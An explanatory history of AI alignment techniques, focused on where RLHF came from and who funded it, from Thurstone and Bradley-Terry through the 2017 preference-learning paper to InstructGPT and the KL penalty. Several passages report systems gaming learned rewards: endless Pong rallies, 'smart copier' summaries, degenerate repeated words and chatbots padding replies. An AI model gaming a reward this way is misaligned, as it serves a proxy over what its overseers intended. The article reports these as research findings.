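# Where AI alignment techniques came from and who paid for them

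## How the origin of a research method can be traced

AI alignment is the field that aims to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend. An alignment technique is a method for getting a system to do this, or for checking whether it does. Companies apply several such techniques to the large language models they release. These models, which are used in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Some of the techniques started outside those companies, and some have roots in psychology or control engineering. Universities, government agencies, foundations and people working in their spare time all contributed.

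The best-known family of alignment techniques is learning from human preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between pairs of outputs, researchers fit a reward model to the choices, and that model scores the system's behaviour during training. In a variant, an AI system does much of the judging, using a list of written principles. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goals that would explain what people do. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network. Its tools include simple probes, which test whether a piece of information is present in the network, and sparse autoencoders, which break the network's internal activity into simpler parts. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail, in order to find its faults before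 others do.

### Citations and acknowledgements

Research leaves two main written traces of where a technique came from. One is its citation genealogy, the chain of citations leading back through earlier papers. A historian starts with a recent paper, finds where it cites the source of its method, and repeats the process with the cited paper. A citation attached to an equation or a training procedure is good evidence of descent, but one in a long list of related work is weak evidence.

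The other trace is the funding acknowledgement, which names the grants or sponsors behind a paper. A grant number is more useful than a sponsor's name alone, because it often leads to a public record that gives the grant's title, amount and starting date, and summarizes what the researchers proposed. If the summary describes the technique, the funder paid for that idea; otherwise it deserves less credit, because it paid only for the people who had the idea.

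Both citations and missing citations can mislead. Authors sometimes cite a former supervisor, a likely reviewer or the founder of the field out of courtesy, so treating every citation as evidence of influence credits a technique to work that did not shape it. Omissions are harder to spot. A good deal of thinking about alignment first appeared in blog posts and on web forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, which academic authors do not reliably cite. Rival laboratories also have little incentive to credit each other, but two groups can reach the same idea separately, so a missing citation proves neither borrowing nor independence. An earlier date on a forum post establishes priority, but not that anyone read the post.

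The largest gap in funding records concerns companies. A paper by company staff usually has no grant line because the employer paid for the salaries and computing, so the authors' affiliation has to serve as evidence of funding. If an author has no employer in the field, a missing grant line may mean that nobody paid for the work. Any count of safety papers by named funder has this problem. Papers also credit grants that were awarded for other work. A doctoral student on a government fellowship will thank the agency in every paper, including papers on subjects the agency never considered when it made the award.

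Tracing a method is harder still when researchers change jobs, because they take half-finished ideas with them and the first paper from the new address credits the new employer. The US Defense Department met this difficulty in the 1960s, when it traced the research behind 20 weapon systems. The project's director, Colonel Raymond Isenson, concluded in the final report, *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), that knowledge passed from scientists to engineers largely through personal contact. His teams learned this by interviewing the people involved. The financial files would not have shown it, since Isenson noted that records had gone missing and that few people had paid attention to the historical accounting of research money. Defence contractors could also recover some of their own research costs as overhead on government contracts, so work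 that looked company-funded might have been partly publicly funded.

### How far back to look

Hindsight is still worth studying for its method, because it traced origins on a scale few historians would have the resources to attempt, and because a rival study soon reached the opposite conclusion.

The project began because officials wanted to know whether defence research was worth the money. One of their hypotheses was that research funded by the space agency NASA and by the National Science Foundation, the main US funder of basic science, could meet military needs well enough to allow cuts to defence research. Teams of military and civilian scientists and engineers examined a set of missiles, torpedoes, sea mines and other equipment, including a howitzer, a transport aircraft and a navigation satellite. They looked for anything new since the previous system of the same kind. When they found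 a new component or technique, they asked its user where it came from, followed up that document or person, and repeated the process until they reached whoever had the idea first.

The teams counted "events", each a fairly short spell of work in which someone conceives an idea and first shows that it is feasible. They documented 710 events and classed 91% as research in technology and 9% as research in science. Even among the science events, 98% were mission-oriented, meaning that the scientist was responding to a recognised practical problem. That leaves one or two of the 710 events as research done purely to extend knowledge. Isenson warned that the scientific sample was too small to support fine distinctions.

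Hindsight credited the Defense Department with directly funding 85% of events and defence-oriented industry with funding another 9%. Between 1945 and 1963, the department had spent about $10 billion on science and technology, while industry and other federal agencies had spent about $6 billion. If every research dollar had been equally useful to weapons designers, close to 40% of the events should have come from the other funders. Isenson thought that either military needs were unusual or much research had been duplicated, and leaned towards the first explanation. The sample probably explains part of the gap, because the department traced only weapons, which tend to draw on research funded by their buyer.

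The 9% for science depends heavily on how far back the teams looked. They followed technology back to about 1945 and accepted some scientific work from as early as 1935. Yet by Isenson's figures, directed basic research took about nine years to reach a weapon system, and some undirected research took 20 years or more, so a window of about two decades was bound to miss some of the slowest contributions. Fewer than 16% of the technology events rested on science from after 1935. The rest applied nineteenth-century theory, came from trial and error, or were inventions that needed no scientific explanation. Engineers used the laws of Newton and Ohm every day, but they had learned them as students, and the teams did not trace who had funded that older work. *Project Hindsight* (1967), Sherwin and Isenson's summary in the journal *Science*, describes the study as comparing recent weapons with similar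 ones in use 10 to 20 years earlier. This comparison leaves out any knowledge the two generations share.

Counting events also requires deciding how much weight to give each one. Hindsight gave the transistor the same weight as an improvement in welding aluminium. Isenson defended this by arguing that a transistor would be of little use in a missile's guidance computer if the other parts were still bulky and unreliable. The argument is fair for one missile but less convincing across many systems, since Isenson also identified transistor technology as one of four bodies of scientific work on which an exceptional number of weapons relied.

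Scientists objected loudly to Hindsight. *Scientists Assail Hindsight, Agencies Mull Broader Study*, a news item in the magazine *Physics Today*, reported that federal officials doubted whether Hindsight had any direct bearing on the usefulness of basic research in general, and that they were thinking of applying its methods to basic research. The National Science Foundation commissioned its own study from the Illinois Institute of Technology. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) covered five civilian innovations: magnetic ferrites (materials used in computer memory), the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, a chemical technique. It sorted events into non-mission research, done for the sake of understanding; mission-oriented research, done with an application in view; and development. It set no 20-year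 limit, and some of its events date from the 1850s. Its history of ferrites starts with crystal chemistry in 1895 and ends with their first commercial use in computers in the early 1950s.

About 70% of the events in TRACES were non-mission research, whereas Hindsight classed only 9% of its events as science of any kind, and just one or two events as undirected. The difference in time windows explains only part of this gap. According to the TRACES timeline, about 70% of the non-mission events had already happened 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38% of the mission-oriented ones. If we discard everything older than 20 years and assume that development work came no earlier than mission-oriented research, the non-mission share falls from 70% to about half, which is still far above Hindsight's figure.

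The rest of the difference must come from the choice of cases and the labels. Hindsight examined improved versions of existing weapons, where one would expect engineering to dominate. TRACES examined new products only up to their introduction, before engineers had begun to improve them. The TRACES teams also classified their own events, under looser definitions, so the creation of a new material could count as non-mission research in TRACES and as technology in Hindsight. Each sponsor got an answer that suited its budget, but that need not imply bad faith, since the choice of cases and cut-off dates was enough to produce it.

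Anyone tracing an alignment technique also has to choose where to start. A history of RLHF could begin in company laboratories in 2017 or with the psychology of choice in 1927.

In 1995 the US National Research Council, part of the National Academies, which advise the government on science, published a chart tracing computing research without percentages. Computer scientists call it the "tire tracks" diagram. Gianchandani (2012) describes its origin and an updated version, and the latest edition appears in the National Academies' *Information Technology Innovation* (2020). Red lines show university research, most of it federally funded. Blue lines show industry research, some of it also government-funded, and green lines show products. Arrows show ideas, software and people moving between the lines in every direction. For example, virtual machines, which let one computer behave like several,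 began in industry in the 1960s; academics reinvented them in the 1990s, and the cloud computing industry built on the result.

Mark Hill, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, said the diagram shows research preceding large industries by decades. Personal computers, one of the older examples in it, passed $1 billion in annual revenue in the mid-1980s but did not pass $10 billion until the early 2000s. The National Academies concluded that this body of work refuted the assumption that the computing industry is self-sufficient.

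The diagram supports that claim, for which a few well-documented cases are enough, but it cannot show what share of the industry's ideas came from public money. A committee chose the arrows as representative examples, the National Academies call the figure incomplete, and the reports before 2012 kept no documentation of the developments behind it. Like Hindsight, it also begins with successes and works backwards, so it leaves out research that led nowhere, whoever paid for it. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of the US Congress, came to a related conclusion in *Research Funding as an Investment* (1986). Its staff accepted that innovations draw on research that is decades old and often from seemingly unrelated fields, but pointed out that economists' studies of past research spending measure an average return, which says little about the return on additional spending.

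### Four steps and five types of funder

The history of an alignment technique divides into four steps, so looking for a single origin is usually a mistake. The core idea is the earliest work that describes the mechanism, whether or not anyone built it. The first demonstration is the earliest experiment in which the mechanism works, often in a small setting such as a video game. Scale-up is the move to large language models. Routine use begins when a company makes the technique a normal part of training or testing the models it releases. Some techniques have not yet reached this step.

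A Hindsight event combines the core idea and the first demonstration. Separating them is useful here because someone with an idea may lack the computers to test it, and whoever owns the computers may have a different funder. The TRACES dispute also suggests tracing the core idea back only as far as the earliest work from which later authors took the mechanism itself, leaving out the general mathematics that any student would know.

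The funders fall into five types, and each leaves a different mark on a paper.

| Type of funder | What it supports | Usual trace in a paper |
|---|---|---|
| Science agency, such as the US National Science Foundation | Research with scientific merit | A grant number, often with a public summary |
| Mission agency, such as the US Office of Naval Research or the defence research agency DARPA | Research that serves the agency's own purposes | A grant or contract number |
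| Philanthropic funder, such as Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | Research that fits the donor's aims | A line of thanks, sometimes with an entry in the donor's list of grants |
| Company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind | Mainly the work of its own staff | The authors' affiliation |
| Unpaid individual | Whatever the person finds worth doing | Often nothing |

These types describe who paid for the work, not why the researcher did it. Mission agencies and companies can both pay for open-ended science. Of the mission-oriented scientific events in Hindsight, the Defense Department funded 73%, industry 19%, and other federal agencies or foreign governments 8%.

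One of Isenson's less famous findings is that a significant number of important scientific contributions came from people their field did not then recognise as experts. The teams looked into a sample of these cases and found much the same pattern in each. Colleagues knew about the work but disagreed over its merit, and the researcher broke with them, moved elsewhere and found new funding. Isenson took this as a reason to maintain several sources of funding in every scientific discipline and every area of technology.

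## Learning from human preferences, 1927 to 2017

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained AI agents to control simulated robots and play video games by showing people pairs of short clips of the agents' behaviour and asking which was better. Histories of RLHF usually start with their paper, "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", but it credits a good deal of earlier work. The researchers took their basic approach from a French robotics group and their way of asking questions from computer scientists in Oregon. Their formula for predicting people's choices dates from 1952, and psychologists were working on the same problem in 1927.

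### The 2017 experiment

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward, but most things people want done have no score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. A programmer would have to define success in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a robot trained on a rough definition might satisfy it and still ruin the egg. The paper connects this difficulty to the worry that AI systems could end up with objectives that conflict with human values.

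Their method runs three processes at once. In the first, a neural network called the policy chooses the system's actions, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more of the reward predicted by a second neural network, the reward model. In the second, software picks pairs of one- to two-second clips from the recorded behaviour, and a person marks one clip as better, calls a tie or declines to judge. In the third, the reward model learns to predict these choices. As it does, the policy trains on its latest estimate of what people want.

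The reward model assigns a number to each moment of a clip. Adding these numbers gives totals R₁ and R₂ for the two clips, and the predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

where exp(R) means the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power R. Suppose each clip lasts 25 time steps, and the model predicts an average reward of 0.08 per step for the first and 0.04 for the second. The totals are 2 and 1, their exponentials are 7.39 and 2.72, and the probability is 7.39 divided by 10.11, or 73%. Only the gap between the totals matters, so totals of 12 and 11 give the same answer. A gap of 3 gives 95%.

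Training penalises the reward model more heavily the lower the probability it gave to the choice a person made. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. In the example, it is 0.31 if the person picks the first clip and 1.31 if the person picks the second. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random one time in ten, because they make slips even when the right answer is obvious. This assumption lowers the 73% to 71% and caps every prediction at 95%.

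To decide which clips to show, the team trained three reward models on different samples of the comparisons. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs of clips as they needed and kept those for which the three models' predictions differed most. They called this method a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

The tests covered eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Each has a true reward, which the team used to measure progress but hid from the system, blacking out the scores on the game screens. On the robot tasks, with 700 human comparisons per task, the system earned nearly as much true reward as ordinary reinforcement learning. With 1,400 comparisons that a program answered using the true reward, it did slightly better than ordinary reinforcement learning, perhaps because the learned reward also gave credit for behaviour that usually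 leads to success.

Atari games were harder, and the results varied from game to game. Contractors made 5,500 comparisons for each one. In the driving game Enduro, the system did better than the same kind of algorithm trained on the true score, because random exploration seldom results in passing another car and people rewarded any progress towards doing so. In Q*bert, the system never cleared the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In Space Invaders and Breakout, it never matched ordinary training, even with computed answers. Each result with human judges comes from a single run, so luck may account for some of the differences.

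The contractors were not experts, but they had instructions to guide them as well as their own taste. For a one-legged robot called Hopper, they were told to favour movement to the right and to use height as a tiebreaker. Before judging a game, they had to play it for five minutes. In these tests, the contractors were passing on goals that the researchers could already write down.

The experiments that best fit the paper's purpose had no reward function. In less than an hour, the researchers made 900 comparisons and taught the Hopper robot to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time. They taught another robot to move forward on one leg with 800 comparisons, and the car in Enduro to stay level with other cars with about 1,300. These results rest on weaker evidence than the benchmark scores, because the researchers judged their own method and the evidence of success is a set of videos.

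People had to keep making comparisons throughout training. When the team gathered all the comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal, and the policy learned odd behaviour that scored well on that part. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless rallies.

The method was cheap because people saw only a small fraction of the agent's behaviour. An Atari run lasted 50 million time steps, which is more than 900 hours of play at 15 steps per second. The 5,500 pairs of clips came to about five hours of footage, or roughly half a per cent of the total. Christiano and colleagues estimated that computing for a run cost about $25, the price of renting a machine with 16 processors and a graphics chip for a day. About 5,000 comparisons took five hours of labour, or $36 at the US minimum wage. Because computing and labour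 cost similar amounts, they thought that reducing the number of comparisons further would bring diminishing returns.

### Earlier machines that learned from judgements

The French group had started from a harder problem than Atari. In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) wanted to train swarms of robots. A swarm's goal is defined for the whole group, so an expert can hardly write a reward for a single robot or demonstrate what it should do, but can still watch two attempts and say which was better. In APRIL, the robot makes an attempt, the expert compares it with the best one so far, and the algorithm updates its estimate of the expert's preferences before choosing the next attempt.

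The estimate is much simpler than a neural network. The algorithm groups the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters, describes each attempt by the share of time spent in each cluster, and scores the attempt as a weighted sum of those shares. It fits the weights to the expert's rankings. To pick the next attempt, it fits a separate set of weights for each of the expert's two possible answers and estimates how good the winner would be on average. This can favour an unfamiliar attempt that might be much better. Christiano and colleagues described the features in this work as hand-coded, which is not quite right for APRIL, since the clustering needs no prior knowledge of the task.

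Akrour and colleagues tested APRIL on two toy problems rather than on a swarm. In one, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth between two hills until it has enough speed to reach the top. In the other, the system chooses drug doses for a simulated cancer patient over 12 months, balancing tumour size against toxicity. A short program acted as the expert. For the cancer problem, it chose whichever treatment ended with the lower sum of tumour size and toxicity. On both problems, APRIL needed about 15 rankings to match inverse reinforcement learning, which began with a full demonstration from the expert.

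In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, also from 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli of Oregon State University proposed asking the expert to compare two short runs that start from the same situation. On most of their problems, a run lasted 10 or 20 time steps. They argued that people find short runs easier to assess, and that the expert then does not need to know how well a complete attempt would turn out.

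Their algorithm assumes that the expert has an ideal policy in mind and tends to prefer whichever run is closer to what that policy would have done. It keeps a sample of candidate policies that fit the answers so far. One version picks questions about situations in which two candidates would behave differently, and a slower version picks the question whose answer would change the estimates most. Wilson and colleagues tested both versions on the same car problem, a pole balanced on a cart, a bicycle, and a two-part robot that swings itself into a handstand, with a program again giving the answers. On the car problem, 50 well-chosen questions worked as well as more than 500 random ones, but for the bicycle, choosing questions carefully made little difference.

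The 2017 team combined the two approaches and removed several of their limits. They replaced APRIL's weighted sum with a neural network that could process game screens directly, and its complete attempts with short clips like the Oregon group's. The two clips in a comparison did not have to start from the same position, because a complex game cannot easily be reset to any position. The reward model therefore had to learn from comparisons that might show a good move from a bad position next to a bad move from a good one. By their own estimate, the team collected about 100 times as many comparisons as the French group but used less than ten times as much human time.

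They also tested different clip lengths. With single frames, they would have needed far more comparisons to get the same result. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per comparison but less per frame. People needed some time to understand even the shortest clip, so the team chose the length at which viewing time began to rise in proportion to clip length.

Neither of the 2012 experiments involved a human judge, but an earlier one did. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) described TAMER, a system that borrowed from animal training. A person at the University of Texas at Austin watched the system act and pressed one key for approval and another for disapproval. TAMER learned to predict these signals and chose the action with the highest predicted approval.

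Nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris, and by the third game it was clearing about 66 lines. The best earlier programs cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. Nineteen people trained it on the car problem, where it acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for a person to respond to each action. The software therefore spread the credit from each key press over the actions taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier. At least a quarter of the trainers on each task could not program.

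TAMER learns from approval rather than comparisons. It looks only one action ahead, on the theory that an attentive trainer has already considered the consequences. Christiano and colleagues considered it less similar to their method than the other two groups' work, but it still shows that fitting a reward model to ordinary people's judgements did not begin in company laboratories.

The 2017 team needed an algorithm to train a policy on the reward model, and wanted one that would tolerate changes in that model as new comparisons came in. For the robots, including the backflipping Hopper, it used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), an algorithm from the University of California, Berkeley, that Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*. TRPO estimates which changes to the policy would raise the reward, but limits how far the probabilities of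 its actions can shift in one update. With this limit, simulated robots learned to swim, hop and walk from simple rewards. An older method that used a fixed penalty instead could not get them to hop or walk forward. For Atari, the 2017 team used a 2016 algorithm from DeepMind.

### Handwriting and taste tests

The formula for predicting choices came from statistics. Christiano and colleagues cite a 1952 article by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry for the equation. Bradley and Terry gave each item a positive strength and set its chance of winning a comparison equal to its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths, so an item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times out of four. Replacing each strength with exp(R) gives the 2017 formula.

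Bradley worked at the Virginia Agricultural Experiment Station, where the items to compare were foods. The Bureau of Human Nutrition and Home Economics' *Sensory Methods for Measuring Differences in Food Quality* reports that food laboratories differed so much in how they chose tasters, prepared samples and set up rating scales that one group's results might not agree with another's.

In *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation*, Bradley (1953) observed that some tasters spread their scores over the whole scale while others used only a section of it. He quoted two food researchers who had found that a wide gap between the scores of two samples shrank when they added a third, better sample. They called such a scale a "rubber yardstick". Paired comparisons avoid this problem because the taster only chooses between two samples, but the number of pairs becomes unwieldy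 when there are many items.

The 2017 team chose comparisons for much the same reason. They found that people could give consistent comparisons of clips more easily than consistent scores. On the robot tasks, the reward model also learned much better from comparisons than from exact totals of the true reward, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari, where the software kept only the sign of each reward, neither kind of data was consistently better.

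For decades the method was used in other fields. Bradley's later survey, *Paired Comparisons*, listed food technology, marketing research and sports competition as the method's most notable applications.

In the 1953 paper, Bradley set the new model beside one by Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, published in 1927, wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. The same specimen can seem better on one occasion than on another. Thurstone defined a scale on which these impressions follow a bell curve around a typical value, and worked out the distance between two specimens from how often judges prefer one to the other. In the simplest case, where impressions of every specimen vary equally, the rule is

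S₁ − S₂ = 1.4142 × x

where S₁ and S₂ are the positions of the two specimens and x comes from a table of the normal curve. If 76% of judgements favour the first specimen, x is about 0.71 and the specimens are one unit apart.

Bradley and Terry's curve has nearly the same shape as Thurstone's but needs simpler arithmetic. Wilson and colleagues used the bell-curve version in 2012, so their method was closer to Thurstone's in this respect than the 2017 team's was. The 2017 paper does not cite Thurstone, and is linked to his 1927 work only through other work it cites.

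Thurstone also saw a weakness that the later formula shares. *Equally Often Noticed Differences* (Thurstone, 1927) gives an example with three specimens, A, B and C. B and C are equally good on average and both are better than A, but judges disagree much more about C. B might beat A in 90% or 95% of comparisons, while C beats A in only 70% or 80%. Anyone relying on those percentages would wrongly conclude that C is worse than B. The 2017 formula has no term for how hard a clip is to judge. This may have added to the trouble with Q*bert, although the contractors could skip pairs they did not understand.

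Thurstone also thought that pooling many people's judgements was safe only if the group was not "split in some curious way with prejudices". Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, raise a similar objection to RLHF. They argue that its optimisation methods came from control engineering, where a goal such as using the least energy has a best solution. Human preferences change over time, depend on how the options are presented, and differ from person to person, yet a reward model compresses them into a single number. This matters much more when people are judging answers to questions than when everyone agrees that the robot should run to the right.

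Lambert and colleagues trace the history from the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662 through the philosopher Jeremy Bentham to the utility theorem of 1947. These works helped establish that preferences can be measured, but none contains a mechanism that the 2017 team reused. The earliest work that did supply the mechanism falls into two parts. Psychologists and statisticians worked out how to turn paired choices into scores between 1927 and 1952, and computer scientists at public institutions were training machines on such scores by 2012.

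### Who paid

| Work | Institution | Funding named by the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Thurstone, 1927 | University of Chicago and Illinois Institute for Juvenile Research | No grant |
| Bradley, 1953 | Virginia Polytechnic Institute | Contract with the US Bureau of Agricultural Economics |
| Knox and Stone, 2009 | University of Texas at Austin | National Science Foundation fellowship; DARPA |
| Akrour and colleagues, 2012 | Université Paris-Sud and the French institutes CNRS and Inria | EU robotics project Symbrion; French research agency ANR |
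| Wilson and colleagues, 2012 | Oregon State University | US Office of Naval Research |
| Schulman and colleagues, 2015 | University of California, Berkeley | Office of Naval Research; Army Research Office; DARPA |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | OpenAI and DeepMind | No grant; thanks to both employers |

Mission agencies dominate the list. All three American university papers from 2009 to 2015 acknowledge defence funding, and the taste-testing work had an agricultural sponsor. The National Science Foundation fellowship supported a doctoral student, and two of the awards behind TRPO were for promising young researchers, so in those cases the agencies were mainly funding individual researchers. The link between Symbrion and APRIL is closer, because the French group developed its method for robot swarms, the kind of problem Symbrion was set up to study.

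It is less certain who paid for the Bradley-Terry model. The agricultural contract covers Bradley's 1953 paper, which began as a talk in September 1952, so the US Department of Agriculture, the bureau's parent, was paying for his work on taste testing in the year the model was published. The department is therefore a likely sponsor of the model too, but the contract for the later paper doesn't prove this. The note to Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* places it in a series by staff of the juvenile research institute, which suggests that the work was part of his job.

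The money for the 2017 paper came partly from Google, which owned DeepMind, and partly from donations to OpenAI, which was still a non-profit. There may have been a third source, since one of the six authors, Tom Brown, gave a personal email address and no employer.

None of the earlier authors presented their work as a safeguard against AI systems with the wrong goals, and their sponsors contributed to an alignment technique without intending to. Akrour and colleagues wanted a way to program swarms. Knox and Stone wanted machines to make fewer damaging mistakes while learning, and gave the example of a self-driving car that should not have to hit road barriers to learn.

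### Did the companies only scale up public work?

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) describes its key contribution as scaling human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks. The paper applied the method to games and simulated robots. Work on language models, such as OpenAI's InstructGPT, came later.

The claim is fair to the core idea but undervalues the experiment. OpenAI and DeepMind were the first to learn a reward from raw images using comparisons made by real people. TAMER had used real people without comparisons, the comparisons in APRIL and the Oregon system were not made by real people, and none of the three had learned a reward from raw images. Success was far from obvious, and the endless rallies in Pong show how easily the experiment could have failed. The low cost was also a discovery, because nobody could have known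 in advance how many comparisons an Atari game would need.

No university had done this first, even though a run cost only about $61 and universities probably had enough computing power. In 2015 the Berkeley group ran TRPO on the same seven Atari games, and each run took about 30 hours on a 16-core computer. The 2017 runs took about a day on a machine with as many processors and a graphics chip. Human judges were not hard to find either, since Knox and Stone had recruited enough trainers for two experiments in 2009.

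A whole project costs far more than one run. To find out which parts of the method mattered on Atari, Christiano and colleagues tested five changes on seven games, with about three runs of each. At $25 each, those 105 or so runs would have cost about $2,600, not counting the robot tests, the main results and any failed attempts. A well-funded university group could still have afforded the computing, though the researchers' salaries must have cost many times more.

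Timing is a better explanation. TRPO appeared in 2015, and DeepMind's Atari algorithm and OpenAI Gym, the toolkit the team used to run its tasks, appeared in 2016. Anyone hoping to produce the result first with the same components had about a year.

Academic researchers had also been working on a different problem. Both 2012 groups treated the expert's attention as scarce and put much of their effort into asking fewer questions, which makes sense when the expert is a busy roboticist. The 2017 team hired contractors who answered a question every three to five seconds, chose the questions by a cruder method and asked thousands of them. This change of approach may explain more of the delay than money does, although that is an inference from the experiments and is not stated in the papers.

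Researchers also carried publicly funded knowledge into the company laboratories, much as Isenson found when he traced the origins of weapons. John Schulman, the lead author of TRPO at Berkeley, was a co-author of OpenAI Gym by 2016. That same year, Schulman, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which the 2017 paper cites as motivation and to explain the strange behaviour in Pong.

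## Preference training and written principles in language models

OpenAI extended the 2017 method from video games to text in three papers. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a model to continue stories in a chosen style and to summarize articles. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) focused on summarizing Reddit posts. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to a wide range of requests and called their models InstructGPT. Paul Christiano, the lead author of the 2017 paper, worked on all three.

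| Paper | Model and number of parameters | Human data | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | GPT-2, 774 million | 5,000 comparisons for a style; 60,000 for summaries | Judges preferred the new story continuations to the original model's at least 86% of the time |
| Stiennon and colleagues | GPT-3 type, 1.3 and 6.7 billion | 64,832 comparisons | Judges preferred the smaller model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size without preference training |
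| Ouyang and colleagues | GPT-3, 1.3, 6 and 175 billion | Written answers to about 13,000 prompts; rankings for about 33,000 | Judges preferred the 1.3-billion model to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion |

Parameters are the numbers that a network adjusts as it learns, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size.

### From game clips to written answers

Much of the procedure carried over from games to language. The language model replaces the game-playing policy, each word or part of a word it writes counts as an action, and the model receives a reward only when the answer is complete. The reward model is another copy of the language model, altered to output a score instead of a word. The OpenAI teams trained the language model on that score using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a simpler successor to TRPO that Schulman and others at OpenAI had published in 2017.

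The 2019 summaries showed how easily judges can reward the wrong thing. The trained models became what Ziegler and colleagues called "smart copiers". They lifted whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles, though they usually skipped greetings and other preamble. Judges still preferred these summaries to human-written ones, by 96% to 4% on Reddit. Copying does keep a summary accurate. When the team checked summaries of 30 news articles, 29 of the copied ones were accurate, compared with six from the original model. But nobody had asked for copying, and the team suspected that some judges were using it as a quick test of accuracy. Judging continued throughout training, so the researchers often noticed poor judging only after a run had ended.

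Stiennon and colleagues fixed this mostly by managing people better. They collected comparisons in large batches, trained the judges, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept checking their work. The judges agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. The models learned to write longer summaries, which judges tend to like, but after a correction for length, judges still preferred the larger model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time.

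For InstructGPT, 40 contractors wrote sample answers for GPT-3 to imitate, then ranked the answers it produced. The resulting 175-billion-parameter model beat the original GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, the InstructGPT models' answers included made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The InstructGPT models produced about 25% less toxic text when prompted to be respectful, but showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias. They also scored lower than GPT-3 on some standard language benchmarks, a drop that Ouyang and colleagues called an "alignment tax" and reduced by mixing ordinary text prediction into the training.

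Most of the prompts came from people trying out earlier InstructGPT models on OpenAI's website. Access to these prompts may have mattered as much as computing power. A university could have hired 40 contractors, but it had no customers' requests to learn from. The team also trained GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two compilations of public academic language tasks. Against the same baseline, InstructGPT won 73% of comparisons on customers' prompts, while the versions trained on academic data won less than 30%.

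OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default for its customers in January 2022 and used much the same procedure for ChatGPT that November, which brought RLHF into routine use. The 2019 acknowledgements list no outside funder, and OpenAI's own teams wrote all three papers. The company had created a for-profit arm in 2019, so investors were now paying for work that donors had partly funded at the start.

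### The penalty for drifting away

Text brought a problem that the Atari experiments had not faced in the same form. A reward model knows only the kind of writing that people have judged, and a language model can find strings of words that score well and mean nothing. When Ziegler and colleagues trained for positive sentiment with no safeguard, the model wrote passages such as "easily easily easily!" Their safeguard was to subtract a penalty from the score:

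R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and r is the reward model's score. The model in training gives that answer with probability π(y|x), and the original model would have given it with probability ρ(y|x). The number β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made an answer 20 times as likely, the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 3, so with β at 0.1 the answer loses 0.3 points. An answer that has become less likely gains points. The average logarithm of the ratio, over the answers the model gives, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

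The penalty keeps the model's output close to the kind of text that the reward model scores reliably, and stops the model from settling on a single high-scoring answer. In the story tasks, the judges were told to look only at style, so the penalty also served to keep the text coherent and on topic.

In one training run, a code change accidentally reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty, so the model learned to produce the text that judges would rate lowest, while still writing fluent English. The judges had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after training had finished.

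OpenAI's two summarization papers credit the penalty to Natasha Jaques and her co-authors. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019), they used it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to train chatbots on signs that users were enjoying themselves, such as cheerful replies, long conversations and typed laughter. Without the penalty, one chatbot asked a question at every turn and filled every reply to the maximum length, because both earned reward. Chatbots trained with it wrote more natural sentences and became more polite. Users still rated their quality low, between 2.3 and 2.6 on a seven-point scale, but chatbots trained without the penalty scored below 1.9.

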